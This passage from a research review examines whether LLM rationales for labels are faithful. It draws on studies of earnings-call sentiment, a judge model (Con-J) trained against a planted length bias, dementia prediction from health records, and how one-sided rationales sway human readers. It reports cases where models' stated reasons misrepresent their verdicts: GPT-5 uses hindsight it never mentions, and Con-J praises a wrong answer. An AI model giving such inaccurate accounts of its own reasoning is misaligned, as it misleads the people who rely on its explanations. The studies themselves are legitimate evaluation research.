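The second measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label, and 0.5 for a tie. Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three judges 0.10 or less. The researchers read Mistral's and Llama's scores as signs of label-aligned reasoning, but an average below 0.5 means that the explanations were more often closer to the other label. The paper gives no score for explanations written with labels hidden, so readers can't tell whether the labels raised or lowered these averages. Embeddings also capture subject better than attitude,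 so an explanation that praises a summary for not reading like extracted sentences may be close to the description of extraction software.

*JANUS* (2026) studies how models present facts when they serve an institutional goal, and its measure avoids several of these problems. A judge model compares each sentence with a neutral statement of the same source fact and scores it 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. Softening a bad fact and amplifying a good one both count as favouring the goal. The judge also scores text written without any goal against the same goal, which provides the missing baseline. The researchers checked the judge's scores by hand. The same approach could test whether a source label makes a judge describe a summary's faults more gently.

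For now, *Faithful or Fabricated?* provides good evidence that displayed labels can change verdicts and poor evidence of how they change the reasons.

### When the cue is what the score is for

A prompt can also shift a model's output by mentioning a purpose. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to rate business sentiment from −1 to 1 in earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors. The calls came from S&P 500 companies between 2022 and 2024. In half the prompts, they added a sentence explaining that the score would later help predict the company's monthly stock return. The score is supposed to describe the call, so its later use should not affect it.

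The researchers tested this by calculating the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They split the results at October 2023, when the model's training data ended.

| Monthly return gap | Before the cutoff (%) | After the cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not stated | 1.07 | 2.24 |
| Purpose stated | 1.55 | 2.27 |

Stating the purpose improved the scores only for months whose outcomes could have been in the model's training data. This is consistent with the sentence prompting the model to use information from training about how the company later performed. If the sentence had only improved how the model analyzed the text, the advantage should have continued after the training cutoff. The two periods contain only 21 and 15 months, but Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern.

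This kind of bias looks like an improvement in accuracy. A researcher who tried both prompts on past data would choose the one that states the purpose, then find that its advantage disappeared on new data.

GPT-5's reasoning about First Republic Bank shows how the shift can happen. The bank held its call on 24 April 2023, a week before regulators seized it. Asked for sentiment in the month to 28 April, GPT-5 gave 0.3 without the stated purpose and −0.55 with it. Its reasons for 0.3 included that the bank had kept 97% of its client relationships and had ample liquidity. For −0.55, it stressed emergency borrowing and the suspended dividend, and it referred to "their failure on May 1, 2023", which nobody on the call could have known about. The reasoning never mentions stock returns or the regression, much as earlier models left out the suggested answer, but OpenAI shows users a summary of GPT-5's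 reasoning, which may omit things. This is a single example, and the model also considered a slightly negative score in its reasoning for the 0.3.

A model's score can shift even when the prompt doesn't state the purpose. Cao and colleagues put a short exchange about whether sentiment predicts stock returns before an otherwise neutral prompt, and this had about as much effect as stating the purpose. Telling the model to check its score for hindsight and correct it reduced the estimated effect by about 45%, though the estimate is too imprecise to say how much of the effect remained.

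The stated purpose seems to bias the score indirectly, by changing which knowledge the model uses, whereas a suggested answer points directly to a particular score. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the purpose out of the prompt and testing the results on data from after the training cutoff.

### A judge that resisted a planted bias

Writing rationales can also protect a judge against bias. Ye, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, 2024) trained Con-J, a judge based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, to compare two answers to a question by writing a rationale and then naming the better answer. They sampled several judgments of each pair from the model, sorted them by whether they matched the human preference, and trained the model to favour the matching ones.

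They then added a bias to the training data. Each maths problem had one correct and one wrong answer, and they padded some of the correct answers with a rephrased copy of the same answer, so that length became a clue to the right choice. In the hardest test, they padded the wrong answers instead. A version of Con-J trained without rationales did clearly worse on this test than the full version once more than about a third of the training data contained the bias. The same happened when the bias was a difference in style, starting at about a fifth of the data. The two versions performed about equally well on ordinary test data.

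Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model having more to learn. A model that outputs only a verdict can fit the biased data by learning to choose the longer answer, but one that must also write a rationale about the mathematics has to follow the mathematics, and it can rely on that when the shorter answer is the better one.

Con-J's results are compatible with those on source labels because the bias enters at a different point. Con-J's bias was a pattern in its training data, and learning to write rationales reduced that pattern's effect on the verdict. The source labels were in the prompt, where they could affect the rationale as the judge wrote it. Con-J's test prompts did not include a label identifying which answer came from the better source, so its results don't show that it would resist one.

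The structured judges did worse than the direct ones on the padded summaries, which are closer to Con-J's test. The materials may explain the difference. One of the maths answers was wrong, so checking the calculation in a rationale could lead the judge to reject the longer answer. The summaries were nearly equal, so little in them could outweigh a cue. Con-J was also trained on thousands of human preferences, while the summary judges were only prompted.

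Suggesting verdicts to Con-J during training helped it judge more accurately. When the model's sampled judgments all chose the same answer, the researchers told it which answer to prefer, once correctly and once incorrectly, to produce a right and a wrong judgment for it to learn from. Without these examples, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4% on maths and from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing. The model learned to imitate the correct judgments and reject the wrong ones, which may have limited the harm from one-sided rationales.

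Con-J resisted the planted bias, but its rationales were still unfaithful. As training improved its verdicts, GPT-4o rated the rationales as less consistent with them. In one problem, soldiers had five days to lay 2,000 metres of line and had averaged 350 metres a day for the first three. Con-J correctly preferred the answer of 475 metres a day for the remaining two days over an answer of 700. However, its rationale described the wrong answer as "straightforward and accurate" and did not mention the miscalculation.

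## Training disease predictors on rationales written for known labels

Con-J learned partly from judgments it wrote after the researchers had told it which answer to prefer. Many developers similarly give a model the correct label, ask it for a rationale, and then train a model to write both. The labels are correct, so the data need not contain anything false, but the trained model may learn to argue for a label without learning to determine which label is correct.

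### Why developers supply the answer

Few datasets come with written reasons, and paying people to write them is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own in a repeating loop:

1. The model, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, sees a few worked examples and writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. The researchers keep the rationales that ended in the correct answer.
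3. For each question the model got wrong, they mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask for a rationale again.
4. They delete the mark, as if the model had written the rationale unaided, and train the original model on everything they kept.
5. The newly trained model starts the next round.

Without the hint in step 3, the model would train only on questions it could already answer, and would soon stop improving. With this method, GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, 12.5 points higher than when it was trained to give answers directly.

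Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes/no decisions produce many poor rationales, because a model is often right by chance. If a rationale is worthless and the model guesses, the rationale has a one in five chance of passing step 2 on a five-option question. The chance is one in two on a yes/no question, which is the form that toxicity labels and most diagnoses take.

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found that adding the correct label to the prompt also considerably raised annotators' scores for the quality of the rationales. Wrong labels led to redundant and incoherent rationales, so a careful reader might catch some of them. The researchers then collected 252,507 rationales written for known labels in 34 Chinese datasets.

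### What changes when the label is missing

In the training data, someone knew the label before writing the rationale. In use, nobody does. Write x for a patient's record, y for the label (1 for disease, 0 for none) and r for the rationale. The training rationales come from P(r | x, y), but the trained model has only x. It has seen rationales for both labels, so a model that learned its data perfectly would mix them:

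P(r | x) = P(y=1 | x) × P(r | x, y=1) + P(y=0 | x) × P(r | x, y=0)

For a patient with a 30% risk of disease, the model writes a rationale supporting disease 30% of the time and one against it 70% of the time. Because every training rationale agreed with its label, the model has also learned to give whichever label its rationale supports. It therefore answers a confident "yes" or "no" in the same proportions and is right 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), whereas always answering "no" would be right 70% of the time.

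This account simplifies real training, but it shows how label-conditioned data could teach preconception bias even if every rationale is true and every label correct. The predictor in effect chooses a label first and then writes a rationale to support it.

### Predicting dementia from health records

Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction*. Their model has a hard medical problem, which is to predict from a person's health record whether a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia will follow within five years. The data come from the UK Biobank health study and cover 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 later received such a diagnosis and 33,764 are controls matched on sex and age. Each record lists the person's earlier diagnoses, test results and habits, with the age at each,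 and stops at least a year before any dementia diagnosis. Records are sparse, with an average of 17.7 entries out of a possible 1,167.

Su and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each training record and its true label, and had it write a rationale using only what was in the record. The rationale was either a free-form paragraph or three steps, the last of which had to agree with the label. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to output either the label alone or a rationale followed by the label.

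They compared the results mainly by ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half:

ROC-AUC = P(case score > control score) + ½ × P(case score = control score)

A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy, by contrast, depends on the cutoff between "yes" and "no" and on how common the disease is. Judging by the error counts, 189 of the 853 people in the test set had the disease. A model that answered "no" for everyone would be 78% accurate, but its ROC-AUC would be 0.5.

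| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC | Mean gain from ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | +0.065 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | +0.030 |
| Three steps, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | +0.005 |

The means cover 504 configurations: three targets, three amounts of training data, four learning rates, two models and seven ways of choosing words during generation. The best configuration trained on rationales scored below the median of those trained on labels alone (0.755). Qwen3-8B, the more reasoning-oriented model, did better than Qwen2.5-7B when trained on labels alone but worse when trained on rationales.

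The number 504 overstates the evidence because it counts each of the 72 trained models seven times, once for each way of choosing words. All 72 models were also tested on the same 853 people. The p-values, some as small as 10⁻⁵⁷, therefore mean little, but the gap is still far too large and too consistent to dismiss.

The best label-only configuration made 124 errors (26 false alarms and 98 missed cases), an accuracy of 85.5%. The best free-rationale configuration made 198 errors (86 false alarms and 112 missed cases), an accuracy of 76.8%, which is slightly lower than answering "no" every time would give.

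Some of the lost ROC-AUC may come from the all-or-nothing verdicts described above. For example, if 200 people have a 60% risk of dementia and 800 have a 10% risk, a model that reports those risks has a ROC-AUC of 0.75. Suppose a second model has the same risk estimates, but writes a rationale for dementia for 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, then gives verdicts that match its rationales. Its ROC-AUC is 0.625.

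The error counts offer some support for the lost-ranking explanation. With only the yes/no verdicts and no risk scores, the best label-only configuration drops from 0.849 to 0.72 and the best free-rationale one from 0.698 to 0.64. The rationale-trained model's risk scores therefore added less to its verdicts. But its verdicts were also worse, so lost ranking can't fully explain its lower performance.

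### Whether the rationales were poor

GPT-5.4's rationales seem to have made sense, though the evidence is one clinical expert's ratings of what was probably a small sample. The expert rated four qualities, apparently out of ten. Rationales for men averaged 8.67 for logic, 8.33 for biomedical correctness, 8.67 for relevance to dementia and 7.83 for fidelity to the record. Rationales for women averaged 8.00, 7.00, 8.00 and 7.00, in the same order.

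The expert did not rate whether a rationale would help distinguish future cases from controls, and Su and colleagues argue that this is where the rationales fall short. A writer explaining a positive label will mention high blood pressure, diabetes or obesity, which sound relevant but are also common among controls. In the best label-only model, the entries most strongly linked to a high score included delirium and Parkinson's disease, which were much more common among cases. The free-rationale model's list also included these, but it added corneal disorders and duodenal ulcer, which are more signs of general ill health than of the predicted disease.

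The label-only model was right and the free-rationale model wrong on 119 people, 42 of whom later developed dementia. For those 42, the free-rationale model typically mentioned diabetes, depression or poor test results but gave them little weight because the record contained no dementia diagnosis. The diagnoses that define the outcome can't appear in anyone's record, since the model is supposed to predict them. They are missing for every case and every control, so their absence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Yet a writer told to explain a "no" can always cite that absence.

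As a second check, Su and colleagues put rationales in the prompt instead of the training data. With five worked examples, the untrained models' mean ROC-AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.552 when they gave only a probability and 0.563 when they reasoned without examples. The researchers conclude that the rationales contain useful information and that the harm comes from training on them. The test does not establish this, because each example also contained a record and an outcome, and the researchers did not test the same five examples without their rationales. The models may have learned from the outcomes, or from seeing what a sensible probability looks like.

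### Whether the rationale swamps the label

Another explanation is that the model barely trains on the label. Training usually averages the error over every token. A rationale in this study has 50–150 tokens and the label has one, so the label makes up less than 2% of the tokens the model trains on. Su and colleagues include this in their own explanation.

Putting the label before the rationale would test this explanation, because a long rationale outweighs the label in training just as much in either order. Su and colleagues trained only with the rationale first and left giving the label more weight to future work.

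Shi and colleagues compared both orders on five kinds of language task, such as detecting stance and classifying topics. The table gives average scores for three sizes of Qwen1.5. For the last row, they calculated the errors on labels and rationales separately and gave them equal weight, so that the length of the rationale no longer mattered.

| Training method | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
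| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate errors, label given directly | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Label-first training lost about a third to a half as much performance as rationale-first training. Swamping affects both orders, so it could well explain the loss they share. The last row supports this, since training on rationales helped slightly at 7B and 32B and clearly at 0.5B once the label had its own weight.

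The models in the last row could also write a rationale before the label, and when they did, they scored 3.7 to 11.5 points lower than when they gave the label directly. Swamping can't explain this loss, because the same trained models produced both scores. The loss must arise when they write the rationale and follow it. Annotators read 400 cases where the 7B model was right when it gave the label directly but wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors came from misreading part of the text, and few from faulty logic.

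On these tasks, part of the loss probably comes from swamping and part from having to follow a rationale. The dementia results can't separate these two causes, because every rationale in that training data came before the label.

### The cardiovascular check

Su and colleagues repeated the comparison on heart disease and stroke, using one configuration of Qwen3-8B with 1,533 training records. The test set had 853 records, of which 171 were cases.

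| Measure | Label only | Free rationale, then label |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.669 | 0.632 |
| F1 (0 to 1) | 0.056 | 0.181 |
| Recall (share of cases found) | 0.029 | 0.123 |

Label-only training ranked people slightly better, but with 171 cases, each ROC-AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the difference could be due to chance. In yes-or-no verdicts, the rationale-trained model found 21 of the 171 cases with about 40 false alarms, while the label-only model found 5 with two or three false alarms. Neither model would be much use in a clinic. Someone who wants a ranked list of patients would choose the label-only model, but someone who needs a "yes" or "no" at that cutoff might well choose the rationale-trained one.

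This is weak evidence that the dementia result extends to other diseases. Su and colleagues also tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they say larger models may behave differently.

### A more reassuring result from persuasive images

Training on rationales written for known labels doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, four small vision-language models learned to judge whether an image supports a message such as "Make coffee at home". Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two labels) was 72.5% to 75.7% when they were trained to write a rationale first, and 72.1% to 74.6% when they were trained on labels alone.

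Unlike in the dementia study, the larger models that wrote the training rationales received several prompts for each image, some of which asked for evidence against the label as well as for it. This may have made the rationales less one-sided, but this remains a guess because this study's main results don't compare them with purely one-sided ones under otherwise identical conditions.

The paper defends label-conditioned rationales more directly by reporting that they are about 92% similar to rationales the same model wrote without the label. However, one of the two similarity measures, BERTScore, is high for almost any two pieces of English. When the researchers applied a standard rescaling to correct for this, the BERTScore similarity fell from 91.8% to 51.4%.

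The larger weakness is that the comparison included only images the writing model had labelled correctly unaided, so the supplied label never conflicted with the model's prior. Such conflicts may be frequent, because smaller models from the same four families had a balanced accuracy of only 51% to 65% before training. They are probably common in the dementia data too, where the record of someone who later develops dementia can look much like a healthy person's.

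A second, more informative test has the same limit. The researchers edited each image to weaken the evidence cited in a label-conditioned rationale, then checked whether the model that wrote the rationale became less confident in its label. Its confidence fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% after irrelevant edits. The cited evidence therefore had some influence on the model's own judgement, at least when that judgement was correct.

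However, checking the rationales would have been almost no help in spotting wrong predictions. After training, automated judges accepted the rationales as true to the image and consistent with the verdict for 74% to 81% of the models' wrong predictions and 72% to 83% of their correct ones.

### Keeping only rationales that reach the right label

Instead of supplying the label, a developer can use step 2 of STaR on its own, in which a model reasons unaided and the developer discards rationales that end in the wrong answer. The remaining rationales are ones a model could write without help. The filter still favours the known label, though, and repeated attempts weaken it. If a developer allows ten tries at a yes/no question, a model that guesses at random will reach the correct answer at least once 99.9% of the time.

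Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, looked at what gets through. They collected 316,000 fact-checked claims, had three large Qwen models reason step by step about whether each was real or fake, and measured how much each step contributed to the verdict. With x for the claim, E for the full rationale and ŷ for the predicted label:

contribution of a step = log P(ŷ | x, E) − log P(ŷ | x, E without that step)

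A step has a negative contribution if deleting it makes the verdict more likely. This was true of 42.85% of the steps in rationales that reached the right label and 41.55% in those that reached the wrong one. Filtering rationales by their final answer evidently does little to improve the individual steps.

Wang and colleagues treat these steps as noise. Many probably are, since most contributions were close to zero and random variation alone would make half of them negative. But a step that counts against the verdict can also be an honest mention of contrary evidence. Their method, LonsRex, scores each rationale by the average contribution of its steps, with a penalty for negative steps. It also favours lines of checking that repeatedly prove useful across several rationales for the same claim. LonsRex could therefore favour one-sided rationales, because a rationale that reported a good reason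 to doubt its own verdict would score worse than one that left the reason out.

The method nevertheless worked well on accuracy. The table shows how Qwen3-4B did on four test sets (per cent correct).

| Training data | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.9 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 68.2 |
| Labels only, 316,000 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 65.1 |
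| All rationales with the right label, 598,000 | 63.9 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 77.7 |
| LonsRex selection, 200,000 | 68.0 | 87.1 | 92.3 | 85.0 |

Training on a more carefully chosen third of the rationales worked better than training on the full set in every case. The labels-only result is more surprising and is the opposite of the dementia result. On PolitiFact++, the model trained only on labels did far worse than the untrained model.

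The likeliest reason is where the test items came from. Su and colleagues tested people from the same cohort as their training data, so any pattern that separated cases from controls in training still worked in the test. Wang and colleagues tested on other collections of claims, many of them newer. A model that learns only labels can pick up quirks of its training sources, such as the writing style of one website, that fail or even reverse elsewhere. Having to write about the claim's content may discourage this, much as writing rationales protected Con-J from a planted preference for long answers. Shi and colleagues found something similar. When they tested models on a kind of task left out of training, those that had also trained on rationales beat those trained on labels alone at every size they trained. (Formatting may have contributed to Wang and colleagues' result too. Their evaluation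 looked for a specially marked answer, while the label-only data used a plain sentence.)

Using a stronger model to write the rationales can make the trained classifier less accurate. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b wrote many more checking steps than the other models and called more claims fake, a habit Wang and colleagues call over-verification. It tended to call a claim fake if it found a problem at any single step. If each check independently flagged 5% of true claims, three checks would wrongly flag 14% of them and ten would flag 40%. Qwen3-4B scored 78.0% on PolitiFact++ without training, but only 56.8% after training on gpt-oss-120b's correct rationales. Removing the rationales that reached the wrong label had removed the false alarms, but the training data still contained the way of reasoning that produced them.

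### Lower accuracy but better-judged confidence

Training a model on rationales can also lower its accuracy while making its confidence more reliable. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without rationales written by GPT-3.5. They allowed GPT-3.5 up to ten tries and kept only rationales that reached the right answer. With rationales, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks.

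To measure reliability, they sampled ten answers per question and took the share of votes for the winner as the model's confidence. They sorted the questions into ten bands by confidence and compared each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of questions in the band) × |accuracy − confidence|

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged across confidence bands and weighted by each band's size. If a model is 90% confident in a band but right 70% of the time, the gap there is 0.2. Training on labels alone greatly increased this error, and adding rationales made the increase smaller on 12 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy held or rose on only seven tasks, so on at least five the model became less accurate but better calibrated.

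Zhu and colleagues also replaced the rationales with blank filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level, so the harm came from the rationales' content. This is weaker evidence against swamping than it appears, because a model learns to predict filler almost immediately, and the rest of training can then improve its label predictions. Their review of 100 errors provides clearer evidence. The model's answer contradicted its rationale in only two cases. In the other 98, the rationale was wrong, missed the point or merely restated the question, and the label followed it.

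Rationales generally helped more on harder tasks. Mathematics, for example, is hard because it takes many steps, and writing them down helps. The dementia result seems to conflict with this pattern, since predicting dementia is also very hard, but the difficulty there is that the record contains little of the information needed, and a rationale can't supply it.

The voting procedure suggests averaging over many rationales for each patient, which the dementia study did not report trying. If a patient's risk is 30% and the model argues for disease in three rationales out of ten, each rationale alone gives a misleadingly firm verdict, but their average gives the right risk. In the example of 1,000 people, averaging would bring the ROC-AUC back from 0.625 to 0.75. It would not help if the model treated "no dementia diagnosis in the record" as convincing evidence every time.

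## How one-sided rationales move later readers

One-sided rationales can also mislead people and models that read them before choosing a label, especially readers who can't check the evidence.

### Which words a rationale cites

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, examined which words DeepSeek-R1 mentioned when it explained its labels. The model labelled 25,000 IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 96.5% accuracy, 7,458 AG News items by topic with 84.7% accuracy, and 70,000 short WikiOntology descriptions by category, such as album or company, with 96.9% accuracy.

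To identify the evidence in each text, Patil trained a linear classifier (a logistic regression) on the same kind of data. Its inputs are the words in the text, and each word contributes to the score for a label:

contribution = prominence of the word in the text × weight of the word for the label

Words with positive contributions support the label and words with negative contributions contradict it. Patil took the five strongest of each kind in every text and measured what percentage of them appeared in DeepSeek's explanation.

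| Dataset | Supporting words, label correct | Contradicting words, label correct | Supporting words, label wrong | Contradicting words, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| AG News | 53.4 | 15.4 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| IMDB | 27.7 | 13.0 | 21.2 | 19.8 |

DeepSeek's explanations included supporting words two to four times as often as contradicting ones when it was right, but fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones when it was wrong. Patil calls this difference support-contra asymmetry and also found it with a second type of linear classifier.

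The meaning of this result depends on which label the words contradict, and the paper is inconsistent about this, referring at different points to the predicted label, the linear classifier's label and the true label. Suppose DeepSeek calls a negative review positive and the classifier gets it right. If the words contradict DeepSeek's label, the explanation mentioned negative words that count against its own conclusion. If they contradict the classifier's label or the true one, the explanation mentioned positive words that supported the mistake. Only the second would be a sign of preconception bias. The paper's most detailed description of the calculation uses the classifier's label, which favours the second reading.

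Even perfect agreement with the classifier would not prove that an explanation is faithful. The classifier's weights show which words predict the label across a dataset, but DeepSeek may have based its label on something else. It might recognise the film, label the review negative because critics disliked it, and then quote "dull" to support that label. Patil acknowledges that the method doesn't measure faithfulness, but also suggests that the asymmetry counts against the explanations being purely post-hoc. That doesn't follow, because a model that rationalizes after the fact would also quote supporting words from the text.

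Patil also deleted words from the news items and had DeepSeek relabel the items. Accuracy was 85.4% without a random set of words, 84.8% without the supporting words and 87.7% without the contradicting ones. The contradicting words evidently affected some labels. But accuracy without the supporting words was about the same as with the full text, and the test didn't show whether the words DeepSeek cited were the ones that influenced its labels.

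### How rationales change plausibility ratings

*Arguments that Alter Minds* tested how one-sided rationales affect a reader's judgement. The researchers took 50 questions from SocialIQA and 50 from CommonsenseQA, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote a rationale for and a rationale against each of the 200 answers. People then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the rationale for it, the rationale against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Another 1,000 ratings without rationales came from an earlier study.

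One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The rationale for this answer describes a bedroom as a private space, while the rationale against it describes a bedroom as communal in many households. Neither adds evidence about the person in the question, but each draws attention to circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely.

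The table shows people's average ratings. The figures without a rationale follow from the changes that the paper reports.

| Questions | Answer | No rationale | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| SocialIQA | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| SocialIQA | Difference | 1.77 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| CommonsenseQA | Correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
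| CommonsenseQA | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | Difference | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

Rationales against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the ratings of correct answers by more than a point. Rationales for an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that people expect an argument to tell them something they need to know. If someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", a reader may infer that it is only plausible, which is a 3 on this scale.

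The drop may also have occurred because the ratings without a rationale came from an earlier round of data collection, and because correct answers started close to the top of the scale, where ratings have more room to fall than to rise. A new group that rated the answers without rationales would have helped rule this out. However, differences between rounds can't explain why rationales for and against the same answers had such different effects.

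The researchers also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 models, and these did not show the surprising drop. Rationales in favour of an answer raised the models' ratings by 0.25 to 0.42 points when the answer was correct and by 0.82 to 1.03 points when it was wrong. OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than the others to rationales against an answer, possibly because an OpenAI model had written them.

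In every condition, rationales brought people's ratings of correct and wrong answers closer together. People could already answer these questions well, so they had little to learn from the rationales, which could easily introduce doubt.

### When readers cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied the opposite situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and the table gives their results in per cent.

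| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Rationales for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |

The results are less clear-cut than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell the difference. Rationales arguing for an answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, so they carried some information. Full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy as two-sided explanations. The advantage of two-sided explanations was that people accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters most when accepting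 a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and has a standard error of about 5 points, so even the 11-point gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

People were poor judges of an explanation's value. They rated the one-sided rationales helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer most often (83% of the time), although a different model had written them afterwards. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

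An earlier paper, *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023), reports that only 20% of the rationales it tested helped people solve a task, and that unhelpful ones misled people into answering new questions incorrectly.

Rationales for wrong answers can also make people distrust the system. For *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had 22 employees of a research lab answer 15 common-sense and elementary science questions. After each question, participants saw another model's answer and a rationale for it written by GPT-3.5. The model's answers were right about 66% of the time for half the participants and 90% for the rest. Those who saw the less accurate answers had less confidence in the rationales, and rated them lower even when they agreed with the answer.

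This loss of trust may be reasonable, since the participants could recognise many of the mistakes and the model was less reliable. The study varied only how often the answers were wrong, so it can't separate the harm of defending a wrong answer from the harm of giving one. Palod and colleagues' participants were more vulnerable, because they usually couldn't recognise a wrong answer and so had no reason to lower their trust.

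### Checking the prediction before explaining it

As a remedy, Mishra and colleagues check an answer before generating a rationale for it. GPT-3.5 answers the question five times without seeing the first model's prediction. If its most common answer matches the prediction, GPT-3.5 writes the rationale. Otherwise, the reader gets no rationale or only a standard message.

This stopped rationales for 58% of wrong predictions on the common-sense questions (187 of 321) and 71% on the science questions (110 of 155). A single answer from GPT-3.5 would have stopped 52% and 66%, respectively.

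These figures don't count the correct predictions that the check also blocks. Suppose there were 900 correct predictions alongside the 321 wrong ones, and GPT-3.5 disagreed with a fifth of the correct ones. The check would then withhold 180 rationales for correct predictions to stop 187 for wrong ones. The share of published rationales that defend a wrong answer would fall from 26% to 16%. Whether that is worth losing the 180 depends on what readers do when they get no rationale.

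The check also can't catch mistakes that both models make, so readers still see those mistakes with rationales that confidently defend them. Mishra and colleagues warn that hiding the failures it does catch could make the system look more reliable than it is. The check doesn't make the rationales that pass it less one-sided.

### Showing the reasoning without the label

Another remedy is to keep the rationale but hide the label, so that annotators can't copy it. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), in *ReasonScaffold*, tested this on 500 conversational utterances, with four annotators for each of two tasks: labeling sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and deciding whether the speaker expressed an opinion. The annotators first worked alone. They then read a model's reasoning about each utterance, without the model's label, and could revise their own labels.

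Agreement rose sharply, though annotators changed very few labels. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment, with 0.74% of labels revised, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions, with 1.05% revised.

These numbers are consistent only if almost all the utterances had the same label. If two annotators each revise 0.74% of their labels, the share of utterances they agree on can rise by at most 1.48 points. For this to raise kappa by 0.22, chance agreement must be at least 93%, assuming it hardly changed between rounds. One label, perhaps "neutral", would then have to cover about 97% of the utterances. For opinions, the same calculation gives about 90%. The jump to near-perfect agreement on sentiment could come from about seven utterances. With three equally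 common labels, annotators would have had to revise at least 7% of their labels to produce the same increase.

Higher agreement also doesn't mean higher accuracy, which Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava didn't measure. All the annotators read the same reasoning, so a persuasive mistake could lead them to agree on the wrong label. Hiding the label offers limited protection, since annotators can easily guess it from an explanation of why a remark is an indirect complaint.

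Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that annotators weren't just following the model, because they revised labels in both directions. But annotators who followed the model could also do this, since the model would favour different labels for different utterances. A better test would compare the revised labels with the model's hidden ones. It would also include a group that reviewed its labels without seeing any reasoning, because some annotators may have noticed their own mistakes.

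### A rationale for every label

Lin and colleagues' approach to memes, with a rationale for each label and a separate model to choose between them, has also been used on news. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, built such a system, called L-Defense, to check news claims:

1. A small trained model searches news reports for the ten sentences that best support the claim and the ten that best support its being false.
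2. A large language model (GPT-3.5 or LLaMA2-7B) writes one rationale for "true" and one for "false", using the matching sentences.
3. A second small model, trained on claims with known labels, reads the claim and both rationales and chooses the label.

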